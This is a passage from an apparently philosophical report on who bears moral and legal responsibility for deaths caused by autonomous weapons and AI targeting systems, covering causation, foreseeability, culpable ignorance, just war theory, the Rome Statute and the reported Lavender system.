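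An event that is not anyone's act can also break the legal chain if it is extraordinary enough, as the collapsing bridge did. Perhaps a lightning strike that scrambled a drone's maps and sent it into a neighbouring country would count. Mistaking a bus for a troop carrier would not, because that is an ordinary risk of using such a weapon. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's remark that more complex autonomous weapons are more likely to behave unpredictably. This weakens commanders' defence on causation, although it is often offered as a reason to excuse them, because the more we expect strange behaviour from a weapon, the less extraordinary any instance of it is. The same article stresses that causing a death is not enough for legal responsibility, which also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and unpredictability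 makes those harder to prove.

### Approving, failing to stop and activating

Imagine three identical strikes on identical houses, each with a different operator. The first operator is in the loop and approves the target. The second is on the loop and lets the attack proceed. The third activated an autonomous weapon an hour earlier and has since left.

The first operator's case is the simplest. Her approval is an act, and if the weapon cannot fire without it, that act is a but-for cause of every death that follows, however little thought she gave it.

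The second operator did nothing, and some philosophers deny that doing nothing can cause anything. Moore, for example, has written that omissions, "being no things at all", cause nothing. The causal condition used here includes omissions, but it needs some limit. Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Spanish Armada lost partly because no Martian spaceships came to its aid. English and American law therefore usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, with exceptions for people who have a special status, who have undertaken the task, or who created the danger. The second operator has undertaken to watch the screen, unlike a cook who happens to walk past it, even one who could have reached the button.

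Her omission is a cause, then, if she had a duty to intervene and intervening would have worked. It can be hard to prove that intervening would have worked. Moore discusses a sailor who fell off a tug that had no life preserver. Even if there had been one, someone would have had to throw it in time and close enough for him to reach. For the operator, much depends on timing. If the weapon fires four seconds after it displays a target and her command takes five seconds to reach it, her silence made no difference, although the person who chose the four-second interval did.

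If two supervisors can each stop an attack alone and neither does, each omission is a but-for cause of the deaths, because either supervisor could have saved the victims by pressing a button. If the system aborts only when both turn their keys, and neither does, then neither omission is a but-for cause, because turning one key would have achieved nothing. Moore reports that people whose omissions overlap in this way mostly escape legal liability, although people whose acts overlap do not. This is hard to accept morally. It would mean that if both supervisors ignored an attack on a wedding, neither would be a cause of the deaths, but if only one ignored it, she would be.

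The third operator, like the first, performed an act. Her act was a but-for cause of the death if the weapon would not otherwise have been searching that area, and the weapon's later selection of the house is a step in the process she started. Her ignorance of the house is highly relevant to the awareness condition but does not affect the causal one. She may have contributed to more deaths than the first operator, since one activation can lead to several attacks.

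### Ninety-eight approvals out of a hundred

In one night, a decision-support system proposes 100 buildings as targets. An operator reviews them all, rejects two because one looks like a clinic and the other like a bakery, and approves the remaining 98. Six of the 98 turn out to have contained only civilians.

Suppose first that her rejection is final. The air force destroys the 98 buildings she approved and spares the clinic and the bakery, which she rejected. Had she rejected any of the others, it would have been spared too, so each approval is a but-for cause of the deaths in that building, including the six approvals she got wrong. This is true even if she was only a rubber stamp, agreeing with the software 98 times out of 100. If a document is invalid without a stamp, the stamp is necessary, however routinely the clerk applies it. A rate of 98 per cent could mean that she barely looked,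 or that she looked carefully at a good list, and we would need to know which before deciding how much to blame her. The commander, the analysts and the engineers may also be but-for causes of the same deaths.

In a variant of this case, any target she rejects goes at once to a second officer, who approves everything. The air force destroys all 100 buildings. If she had rejected one of the 98 targets she approved, the second officer would have approved it and the people inside would have died anyway, so none of her 98 approvals is a but-for cause of a death.

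Thompson calls her defence the excuse from alternative cause: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It is common in organisations because it is often true there. He objects that it would excuse everyone in turn, as it would in the firing squad. Following Hart and another legal philosopher, Tony Honoré, he would count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. Without the second officer, each of the 98 strikes would have needed the operator's approval, so she is a cause of them all. The second officer is a cause of the strikes on the clinic and the bakery.

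The second officer never opened the 98 files, so he is less like another soldier in the firing squad than like Billy, whose rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not got there first. According to Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges likewise hold that the fire that burned a house down caused the loss, even if a second fire was about to arrive. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the operator's degree of responsibility is 1, compared with 1/10 for each soldier in the squad, because the deaths depend on her approval once we hold fixed that the second officer did nothing with those files.

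One could defend the but-for test by describing the deaths more exactly. If the second officer takes 30 seconds to approve a file, the operator's approval brought the deaths forward by 30 seconds, and without her they would not have happened at that moment. Moore warns that if we describe effects finely enough to remove every counterexample, everything seems to become a cause of everything else. Delay matters more when it gives the victims a chance to survive. If the second officer takes 20 minutes and the family was about to leave for the market, a rejection might have saved them. Moore describes courts that, in effect, ask whether the harm would have been less likely without the act, and on that test her approval counts.

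Suppose instead that both officers click "approve" on the same file and the system discards the slower click. The slower officer is in much the same position as the bomber crew whose release jammed. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that in particular cases an accomplice's act need only have been capable of contributing, so on that view the slower officer may still be an accomplice.

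In the second version of the story, somebody decided that rejected files should go to an officer who approves everything. That person is easy to overlook but is also a but-for cause of the deaths, because without that decision the people in the clinic and the bakery would have lived. Thompson recommends looking for people like this, who designed a faulty process or could have changed it and did not.

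### Commanders, designers and operators

If all these people are causes, we need some other basis for deciding whom to hold responsible first. In *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) start with commanders, who they think are normally responsible, and then turn to designers at the beginning of the causal chain and remote operators at the end. In a footnote, they mention causation as a further requirement but set it aside to concentrate on control, by which they mean deciding freely and knowingly. Their order therefore does not rank people by their causal contribution.

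Royakkers and Olsthoorn assign responsibility first to commanders because, even with a fully autonomous weapon, somebody plans the operation, sets the weapon's limits and decides to deploy it. They see little difference in responsibility between deploying such a weapon and dropping a bomb from a great height. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that it is unfair to blame an officer for the behaviour of a learning machine that he could not control. They reply, following Champagne and Tonkens, that a sufficiently senior officer can accept responsibility in advance, and that if nobody is willing to, nobody should deploy the weapon. That would settle whom to punish, but it is less clear that it settles who deserves blame, because a promise to answer for whatever happens does not give the officer any more foresight.

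Designers' responsibility matters because it may be unjust to blame a commander for a malfunction or a programming error. In October 2007, a robotic gun in South Africa malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen. Royakkers and Olsthoorn argue that designers should be legally liable if they fail to take reasonable care, because designers know the most about the technology and are best placed to prevent such accidents. They add that without liability there is hardly any incentive to learn from mistakes, but concede that armed forces rarely hold designers responsible for accidents caused by poor design. Miller argues that designers, manufacturers and operators share responsibility if they knew how unpredictable the weapon was.

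Sparrow gives two arguments against holding designers responsible. The first is that a system's autonomy breaks the causal connection between the designers and what it does. This argument is weaker, because a machine is not the kind of thing whose choices can break that connection and because, as Royakkers and Olsthoorn point out, even a learning weapon's initial programming limits what it can do. The second is that if the designers tell the buyer that a weapon cannot reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, a commander who sends it into a town anyway should answer for the result. His decision does look like a free and informed intervening act. Royakkers and Olsthoorn suggest in reply that designers may have a moral obligation not to introduce such a weapon at all. Much probably depends on how specific and prominent the warning is. If a designer reports that the weapon misidentifies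 one person in five after dark, the commander has the information he needs to take responsibility for using it, which he would not get from "errors may occur" on page 300 of a manual.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn complain that other writers neglect operators, although operators are the closest to the killing. They worry that abstract images and automated advice can leave an operator with so little control that the decision is no longer really hers, so it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for it. This objection is about awareness and freedom. If her click was needed to fire the missile, she helped to cause the death even if she clicked in a daze.

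Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter, defends the priority of commanders more firmly. He argues that no weapon, from rifles to cruise missiles, has ever had intentions, and that algorithms don't change this. The intention has always belonged to the people who authorise the weapon's use. A commander who lets a system engage certain kinds of target within certain limits delegates the execution of the attack but remains responsible for it. When the fighting is too fast for anyone to intervene, he is responsible for the earlier decisions in which he set those limits. Filler thinks that acting on a recommendation without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering artillery fire on an unverified report, and that any gap in accountability comes from institutions' choices, not the technology.

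Filler's main illustration is a US Navy captain who loses her command after her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin. The example is weaker evidence about moral responsibility than it seems, because a navy can have good reasons to remove captains after collisions whether or not they deserve blame. Filler argues that leaders lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. If the captain trained her officers badly, she contributed to the collision through that failure. If she trained them well and one of them ignored her standing orders, she still held the duty, but it is hard to see what she did to cause the deaths. A commander who activates a weapon cannot say the same, because he did something that led to the killing. Filler does not conclude that the commander is to blame for whatever the weapon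 does. He notes that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, and he locates the fault in authorising a system that nobody can reliably understand in the conditions of its use.

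## What a person who kills must know or be able to foresee

The awareness condition requires only that a person knew her act might lead to the death or could reasonably have foreseen this. It therefore covers both a pilot who wants someone dead and a pilot who carelessly overlooks him. How much blame each pilot deserves must be judged separately and depends heavily on her state of mind.

### One strike, five states of mind

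A pilot bombs a warehouse at night. The bomb destroys rockets on the ground floor and kills a caretaker who is asleep upstairs. Here are five versions of the story:

- She intends his death. She has a grudge against him and bombs the warehouse to kill him.
- She foresees his death. She only wants to destroy the rockets, but she knows that he is at home and that the bomb will kill him.
- She consciously risks his death. She has seen washing on the balcony and thinks there is a one in three chance that somebody is in.
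- She fails to foresee what she should have. The target file mentions the caretaker, but she spent the 20 minutes she had for reading it on her phone, and it never occurs to her that anyone lives there.
- She could not have foreseen his death. She read the whole file, three weeks of surveillance showed an empty building, and he moved in an hour ago.

We can tell intending from foreseeing by asking whether her plan would have failed if he had survived. In the first version it would have, but in the second it would not have, and she would have been relieved. A person can intend a death without expecting it. A pilot who drops a bomb from a great height hoping to kill one man intends to kill him, even if she thinks she will probably miss.

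The pilot meets the awareness condition in every version except the last, but she may not be to blame, because she may have a justification. If the rockets were about to hit a city, the need to destroy them might justify causing a death she foresaw, and could more easily justify a one in three risk of a death. The pilot who never read the file cannot claim to have weighed the caretaker's life against anything. So knowingly taking a risk is not always worse than overlooking it. A pilot who considers the caretaker and rightly goes ahead deserves less blame than one who didn't bother to find out he existed.

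The awareness needed for responsibility need not amount to knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the philosopher Gideon Rosen's case of Dorfman, who buys arsenic to poison his wife. Dorfman believes the chemist, who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he has no good reason for his belief and doesn't know that the powder is poison. The powder is arsenic, and his wife dies. Dorfman is as guilty as if he had known. Likewise, a pilot who believes a flimsy rumour that a cellar is full of refugees and bombs it anyway cannot excuse herself by pointing out how poor her evidence was.

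Philosophers disagree about whether a person who kills must have the relevant belief in mind at the time to be blamed. Michael Zimmerman thinks she must. His critics think a belief can count even when she is not attending to it. A pilot may know that a market opens at eight, for example, while concentrating on the crosswind. The critics also object that on Zimmerman's view people could escape blame by avoiding the thought that they were doing wrong. They seem right about this, since a bomber crew that has learned not to think about the people below is hardly less to blame for killing them.

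### This death, or a death of this kind

Philosophers also disagree about how specific the belief must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some, including Zimmerman, hold that a person must have believed that her act could result in exactly the kind of event that occurred. Others require only a more general belief, for example that somebody might get hurt.

Even the stricter view requires a person to foresee only the kind of event, not the particular victim. If the pilot thought the caretaker might be at home but killed his visiting sister instead, the pilot could not escape responsibility by saying she had expected somebody else.

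Suppose the bomb bursts a tank of chlorine that nobody knew about, and the gas kills three farmers two kilometres away. The pilot believed that someone might die, so on the general view she foresaw enough to be responsible for the farmers' deaths. That seems too harsh, because she had no reason to think anyone so far away was in danger. But the stricter view can be too lenient. If she expected the blast to kill the caretaker and he suffocated under the rubble instead, she could deny responsibility on the grounds that she had foreseen a different kind of death.

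A better question is whether the death came from the danger that gave her a reason to hold back. The caretaker's death came from that danger, no matter how the building killed him, but the farmers' deaths did not. Feinberg's analysis of fault, which requires the harm to be of the sort that the act made likely, gives the same results.

The difference between foreseeing a particular death and foreseeing deaths of a kind matters most when there are many strikes. Suppose an operator approves 98 buildings in a night, and each has a 5 per cent chance of containing only civilians, independently of the others. Each approval is probably correct. But the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁹⁸, or more than 99 per cent, and she should expect about five mistakes. If she knows the error rate, she can foresee that some families will die, though not which ones. The commander who decided that this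 error rate was acceptable can foresee it too, and he has more power to change the rate.

### Ignorance of fact and ignorance of wrong

Aristotle accepted ignorance of particular facts as an excuse, but not ignorance of what is right. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, report little disagreement among philosophers that a factual mistake excuses a person who is not at fault for making it. They give the example of someone who puts sugar in the tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic.

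The second part is much more controversial. Imagine two pilots who each bomb a bus full of teachers. The first believes on good evidence that the bus is carrying troops. The second knows who is on board but believes that killing them is right because they teach the enemy's children. Rosen argues that moral ignorance excuses in the same way as factual ignorance. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the second pilot if she grew up among people who all shared her belief and she is not at fault for holding it.

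Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert, think blame is a response to a lack of proper concern for other people. The first pilot may care a great deal about civilians, while the second treats the teachers' lives as if they did not matter. Her belief that this is morally acceptable does not change that. William FitzPatrick objects that people deserve blame only if we could reasonably have expected them to do better.

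Harman and Talbert's view explains why "I thought they deserved to die" sounds more like a confession than an excuse. FitzPatrick's objection is strongest when a person's upbringing has left her almost unable to question what she was taught. But she may lack the general capacity to understand moral reasons, as the child soldier does, and that would exempt her even if moral ignorance is not an ordinary excuse. Moral and factual ignorance can also be hard to separate in practice. "There are no civilians in that town" is a factual claim, but people may believe it because they despise the town's inhabitants.

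### The pilot who skips a check

Before releasing a bomb, a pilot is supposed to spend two minutes checking her target against a list of protected buildings. One night she skips the check and destroys a clinic, believing it is a barracks. Headquarters had added the clinic to the list that morning. If she is to blame for not knowing this, her ignorance is culpable, and most philosophers think culpable ignorance is not a full excuse.

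Holly Smith calls an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant in this way a "benighting act". On the usual account, the pilot's blame for bombing the clinic derives from her blame for skipping the check, which philosophers call tracing. Smith is among the few who doubt that culpable ignorance fails to excuse. On such a view, the pilot might be to blame only for skipping the check, just like a colleague who skipped the same check before bombing a real barracks. The two may well be equally careless, but only the first is also responsible for destroying a clinic, as with the two pilots whose bombs had different fuses.

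Tracing leads to a difficulty that Rosen and Zimmerman turned into a general argument. Applied to the pilot, it runs as follows:

1. She bombed the clinic out of ignorance, so she is to blame for bombing it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from something else she did or failed to do, such as skipping the check, and she is to blame for that.
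3. She is to blame for skipping the check only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.
4. If she didn't know, we must look for a still earlier lapse and ask the same questions about it.
5. The search can end only with something she did while consciously believing that, all things considered, she should not do it.

On Rosen and Zimmerman's view, the pilot is to blame if she thought "I ought to check this, but I want to get home". But suppose her instructor told her the list was only for auditors, nobody in her squadron uses it, and she skips the check without thinking it wrong. She is then blameless on their view, unless she had earlier ignored a warning she knew she should heed. Since people seldom act against their own clear judgement, the argument implies that most people who do wrong out of ignorance are not to blame. Rosen adds that we can hardly ever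 be sure who is to blame.

Some critics agree that blame requires awareness but require less of it. Alexander Guerrero argues in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007) that a person who recognises that an act may well be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if her uncertainty is not her fault. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless hold that awareness of a risk is enough. If the pilot suspects that the list is occasionally useful, that may be enough to blame her, because she also knows what a bomb does to a building full of people. This is probably the most useful reply for cases of killing in war, where almost everyone knows that mistakes can be fatal.

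FitzPatrick goes further and holds that ignorance is culpable when it results from vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity, provided the person had the ability and opportunity to do better. So if the pilot believed her instructor only because it was convenient, she is to blame, even if she never saw anything wrong with doing so. Neil Levy replies that we cannot reasonably expect people to correct a fault if, from their own point of view, they have no reason to think they have it. However, Levy's view would give the most arrogant pilot the best excuse, since she is the least likely to suspect that she is wrong.

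In the hardest version, she forgets. She intends to run the check, but a radio call about fuel distracts her and she never comes back to it. She isn't lazy or callous, and she did nothing wrong earlier. The philosopher George Sher describes a similar case in which a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute there keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. Sher, Randolph Clarke and others think such people can be to blame because they could and should have remembered.

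Levy objects that people do not control whether a thought comes to mind at the right moment, so remembering is partly a matter of chance. It is also unclear how to establish that someone could have remembered. Sher asks whether the person would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations, and Clarke looks at the person's past record. If the pilot remembered the check on 199 of her last 200 flights, she was plausibly able to remember it this time. But a pilot in her twentieth hour without sleep may have lost that ability.

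The critics seem to have the better case, because Rosen and Zimmerman's conclusion would excuse nearly all carelessness, including carelessness with bombs. But Rosen and Zimmerman are right to distinguish the pilot who forgets from the one who wanted to get home. The forgetful pilot deserves less blame, and some of the remaining blame may belong to whoever designed a safeguard that one radio call could defeat.

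In *Technology, Ethical Responsibility, and Blameworthiness in Just War Theory*, the political scientist Joseph Picek (2014) applies the same range of blame to drone crews. He argues that a person who acts in ignorance is fully to blame if she was grossly negligent or deliberately avoided information, and not at all to blame if others deceived her or she had no time to find out. He adds that a commander who withholds relevant information from a crew is responsible for the effects. So if headquarters knew about the clinic and kept it off the list, the pilot could have run the check perfectly without learning of it, and headquarters would be to blame for her ignorance.

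### Soldiers who wrongly believe that their war is just

A soldier may correctly judge that every building he attacks is a legitimate target and still be wrong about whether the war is justified. Just war theory, the main Western tradition of thinking about the ethics of war, has one set of principles for when to go to war and another for how to fight. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer treats the two sets as independent. On his view, which he calls the moral equality of soldiers, those who obey the rules of fighting do no wrong by taking part, even if their country has no good reason to be at war. He concludes that "their war is not their crime" because governments use law, patriotism, persuasion and lies to raise armies.

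In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2004) replies that these pressures are at best excuses. They may mean that an invading soldier is not to blame for killing people who are defending their country, but they do not make the killing permissible. Walzer himself says that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for his gun cannot plead self-defence, and McMahan thinks the invader is in much the same position, because the defenders have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed.

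McMahan points out that if an invader were justified because he reasonably believed his war was just, then a crew would also be justified, and not merely excused, in bombing a children's hospital that they reasonably took for a munitions store. Even then, he thinks, only a minority of soldiers in unjust wars would be justified, since few have looked into whether their war is just as carefully as killing people requires.

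The two main excuses McMahan considers are duress, which bears on freedom, and blameless ignorance. In *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*, a chapter adapted from his book *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that ignorance is a stronger excuse when the soldier had better evidence for his false belief, and a weaker one when more is at stake morally. Suppose a soldier has moderately good evidence that his war is just. His belief may excuse him almost completely if the war is small and he is unlikely to see any fighting, but it excuses him much less if he will probably kill many people and help to bring about a catastrophe.

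McMahan compares two moral mistakes a soldier could make, fighting in an unjust war and refusing to fight in a just one. He gives three reasons to think that fighting is usually morally riskier. First, killing innocent people is generally worse than failing to save them. Second, he assumes that no war is just on both sides, while some are unjust on both, so more sides must have fought unjustly than justly. For example, if six out of ten wars have one just side and the other four have none, only six of the twenty sides are just. Third, people tend to believe that their own side is right, so a soldier's confidence in his cause is weak evidence that it is just.

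The second reason is a rough guide, because a soldier usually knows something about the particular war he is fighting. McMahan thinks that obeying an order to fight is less risky for a Norwegian than for an American, given their countries' records, and that his argument applies with less force to wars of defence. If a government secretly planned an invasion and its intended victim struck first, any of the government's soldiers who knew nothing of the plan might have a full excuse for resisting. But he doubts that most soldiers have a full excuse. There have been many unjust wars, yet soldiers very rarely refuse to fight. He finds it hard to believe that nearly all of them thought carefully and reached the wrong answer, and thinks it more probable that most did not think much about whether their war was just. He concludes that their excuses are usually partial.

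In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2010) argues that McMahan asks too much of soldiers. Experts disagree about what makes a war just, so we can hardly expect the average 19-year-old to know. Governments can also hide the facts. They may have secretly provoked the attack they claim to be responding to, or passed up a chance of peace. Lazar adds that if most people accept Walzer's doctrine and armies teach it, this gives soldiers an excuse for not investigating whether their war is just. He also thinks people should get some latitude when a mistake could get their families killed.

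This last point also counts against Lazar's position, because the people the soldier might wrongly kill have families too. Lazar's other points are stronger, especially for conscripts in countries with no free press. McMahan replies that people in such countries know to expect lies, but someone can know that their government lies without knowing what is true.

### Lazar's dilemma

McMahan also uses responsibility to decide whom soldiers may kill. On his view, a person who is morally responsible for an unjustified threat to somebody else is liable to attack, meaning that killing him would not violate his rights. Lazar distinguishes two levels of responsibility in this theory. A gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man who later attacks his former boss is minimally responsible for the attack, because she chose to sell weapons and knew that buyers sometimes misuse them. The attacker is maximally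 responsible, because he is also to blame. Minimal responsibility is much weaker than responsibility as this report uses the term, which requires that a person be open to praise or blame.

Lazar argues that McMahan has no good place to set the threshold for liability. If it is high, so that only people who are substantially to blame are liable, many soldiers on the unjust side fall below it, some because they have good excuses and others because they contribute very little. An American Nimitz-class aircraft carrier, for instance, has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, and many of the crew are cooks, medics and mechanics. Since soldiers cannot tell in battle which of their enemies are liable, they could not fight without killing people who are not liable, so in practice they would have to be pacifists.

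If minimal responsibility is enough for liability, those soldiers are liable, but so are a great many civilians. Civilians pay taxes, vote and encourage their children to enlist, and a mathematics teacher may have taught a gunner the skills he uses. Lazar thinks this leads towards total war, in which few people besides children are safe from attack.

McMahan replies, first, that most civilians bear so little responsibility that killing them would be disproportionate and, second, that killing them would almost never stop the threat. Lazar answers the first reply by accusing him of a double standard, because McMahan rejects soldiers' excuses one after another but simply asserts that civilians are hardly responsible. The second reply would protect most civilians in practice, since bombing taxpayers rarely stops an army. But it makes their safety depend on whether killing them would be effective,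 which is a weaker protection than most people think civilians have.

Walzer replies that McMahan's account of responsibility suits ordinary life but that nobody could apply it on a battlefield. This is a good objection to deciding whom to shoot by how much each person is to blame, but a much weaker one to blaming people individually after the war, when there is time to find out what each of them knew. The threshold for blame can therefore differ from the threshold for liability to attack, and Lazar's dilemma is only about the second.

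### Intent, knowledge and "should have known" in law

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. Article 30, as published in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, normally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. A person intends a consequence if she wants to bring it about or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

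This definition of intent is broader than the everyday one. It covers both the pilot who wants to kill the caretaker and the pilot who only wants to destroy the rockets but knows that the caretaker will die. Meeting the definition is not necessarily a crime, since the death of one civilian in an attack on rockets may be lawful if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The pilot who neglected to read the file does not meet the definition, however careless she was.

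The pilot who thinks there is a one in three chance that someone is at home is harder to classify, because she is aware only that a death may occur. Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, describes how the court's judges first treated such cases. They ruled in the case of Thomas Lubanga in January 2007 that Article 30 included *dolus eventualis*, a form of conscious risk-taking, but declined to rely on it in the case of Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui in September 2008. According to a commentary from the Case Matrix Network, Article 30 does not include recklessness or gross negligence, whereas trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted recklessness for killing. The wording of Article 30 supports the commentary, since "will occur" is hard to read as "might occur".

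Article 28 sets a lower standard for military commanders whose forces commit crimes. As quoted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, it applies to a commander who knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that his forces were committing crimes or about to do so. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish the crimes. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* stresses that a commander must have breached a duty to be guilty, and that his rank alone is not enough. It also quotes the legal scholar Roger Clark, who warned that requiring actual knowledge would be "an invitation to the commander to see and hear no evil".

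The court has given little settled guidance on this standard. In 2016, trial judges convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over crimes his troops committed in the Central African Republic. They found that he actually knew of the crimes and, according to an ICC hearing transcript, saw no need to rely on "should have known". The appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two. *New Court, Same Division*, an article on the case, describes continuing disagreement about what degree of fault the law requires and whether a commander shares in his troops' crimes or commits a separate offence by neglecting his duty.

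Article 28 is also limited because it applies only when the commander's forces have committed a crime. Suppose he should have known that his pilots never check the list of protected buildings, and one of them bombs the clinic, honestly believing it is a barracks. If her mistake means that she lacked the intent the crime requires, she has not committed that crime and he is not responsible for it under Article 28, even though he may be morally more to blame than she is.

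There are good reasons for the law to differ from morality here. A pilot who is convicted can go to prison, and prosecutors must prove what was in her mind, so a demanding standard protects people from punishment for honest mistakes in combat. A court must also find her guilty or not guilty before it considers a sentence, whereas moral blame comes in degrees. The case for punishing negligence is stronger for commanders, because they can find out what their troops are doing and might otherwise prefer not to. If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, some commanders who would be convicted under Article 28 deserve no moral blame, because it never occurred to them that they ought to ask.

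The law also has to work for people who disagree about who is in the right. Lazar notes that almost every country believes its own cause is just, so if the law gave soldiers in just wars more freedom to kill, both sides would claim that freedom. McMahan accepts that the law may need to treat soldiers on both sides equally for this reason, even though he thinks that only those with a just cause are morally permitted to fight.

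## Whether the human in the loop can foresee what the weapon will do

The pilot who bombed the clinic could have avoided her mistake by reading a list. An operator who approves targets proposed by software may have no such list, and she can fail to foresee a wrongful death for three reasons. The system may behave unpredictably. She may be unable to see why it proposes a target, and so be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Or the system may be fairly reliable and easy to question, but she may have stopped questioning it.

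### Weapons that behave unpredictably

Miller blames commanders for deploying weapons they knew to be unpredictable, but he does not think that deploying one is always wrong. People often object that nobody can have meaningful human control over such a weapon, meaning enough influence and understanding to be responsible for what it does. Miller replies that control comes in degrees and that unpredictability reduces it without necessarily removing it. Whether the remaining control is enough depends on the circumstances. It helps if the software cannot keep learning during a mission, if the explosive charge is small, if the range is short, if the sensors supply good data and if civilians left the area long ago. More hesitantly, he also counts what is at stake in the war, such as Ukraine's survival.

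A commander who sends a drone with a grenade-sized charge and a range of three kilometres to search a line of trenches that civilians abandoned a year ago cannot predict whom it will attack or when. But he has a good idea of the worst it is likely to do, which is most of what he needs to know to decide responsibly. An artillery officer likewise cannot predict where each fragment of a shell will land. If the commander puts a much bigger warhead on the same drone and sends it over a city, the software is just as predictable, but the drone could now hit an apartment block full of people.

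Miller therefore seems right that a commander can use some unpredictable weapons responsibly, so long as he can limit what they may do. High stakes, such as a threat to a country's survival, may justify a greater risk, but they don't help anyone foresee what a drone will do. If we counted them towards control, a government could claim more control over its weapons simply because it was losing the war.

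As in the case of the burst chlorine tank, Miller's view of who is responsible needs to be limited to the kinds of failure a person could foresee. A commander who knows only that a drone sometimes gets lost has had no warning that it might explode in its crate. In Miller's own example, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one when nobody can intervene. The commander has no such defence there, because anyone who sends such a weapon out near traffic can foresee that mistake.

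### A hundred errors in a thousand

A system's errors can be very predictable in number over many cases even when no one can predict whether it will be wrong in a particular case. Suppose software proposes 1,000 people as enemy fighters, and in tests 10 per cent of its earlier proposals were wrong. An officer who approves the whole list can expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 of them not to be fighters. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the true number almost certainly lies between 70 and 130.

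As with the 98 buildings, she can foresee wrongful deaths without knowing whose they will be. That meets the awareness condition but does not yet make her blameworthy, since she may have a justification. Still, the total should change how she thinks about the risk. If killing 900 fighters does not justify killing 100 bystanders, it is hard to see how approving a typical name on the list could be acceptable, since approving the whole list amounts to making that decision 1,000 times. Someone who would refuse to approve the whole list but would approve a typical name on it has probably underestimated the risk because one in ten looks small.

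Nobody calls a transport minister a killer for opening a motorway, though she can predict that people will die on it. Her case differs from the army's because drivers mostly choose to use the road and benefit from it, and she isn't aiming at any of them. The 100 people on the list gain nothing from the risk, and the army attacks each of them on purpose, having mistaken them for somebody else.

Whether anyone is to blame for the 100 errors depends largely on how much work it would have taken to find them. Suppose a half-hour review of each file would catch 80. Reviewing 1,000 files would then take 500 hours, or a 50-hour week for ten officers. At 20 seconds a file, one officer could finish the list in under six hours. A commander who chooses the short review can foresee that errors the longer one would have caught will kill people. He might be justified if the enemy were going to attack in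 the morning, but not if the targets would still be there the following week. Much of the blame for those 80 errors belongs to the commander, because the officer reviewing the files did not choose the schedule.

An average can also hide a pattern. Perhaps 100 of the files rely only on a phone number, and 60 of these are wrong, compared with 40 of the other 900. Anyone who knew this could set the 100 files aside and reduce the expected errors from 100 to 40. People who say they couldn't tell which files were wrong may therefore just not have looked for a pattern.

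### Lavender

The figures of 10 per cent and 20 seconds come from a real dispute. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that the army had checked a sample of the system's output and found it right about 90 per cent of the time. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

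The army denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt the early reports. They think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

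The public evidence does not settle who is right, but on each account somebody could foresee errors. If Abraham's sources are right, the commanders who accepted the error rate could foresee them, as could any reviewer who knew the rate. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders who set the required level of confidence could foresee them, because accepting 90 per cent confidence means accepting that about one target in ten will be wrong, if the confidence figures are accurate. If analysts did examine every target independently, they had more opportunity to notice mistakes than the 20 seconds Abraham reports would allow, which makes a careless analyst more to blame.

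An error rate for identifications also leaves out many of the deaths. Miller writes that the Israeli army seems to have accepted extreme risk to tens of civilians for each militant it targeted. If so, commanders could foresee that civilians would die even when the software had correctly identified a militant.

### When the operator cannot see the reasons

Even the designers of a machine-learning system often cannot explain why it produced a particular result, which people call the black box problem. The operator usually knows less. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a fictional attack in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. An army's algorithms scan satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. At one of them, unmarked trucks that could be carrying rockets or flour come and go from a disused community centre. If the operator's screen shows only "possible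 target, 87 per cent", she doesn't know what to look into, but if it shows that the trucks prompted the warning, she can try to find out what was in them.

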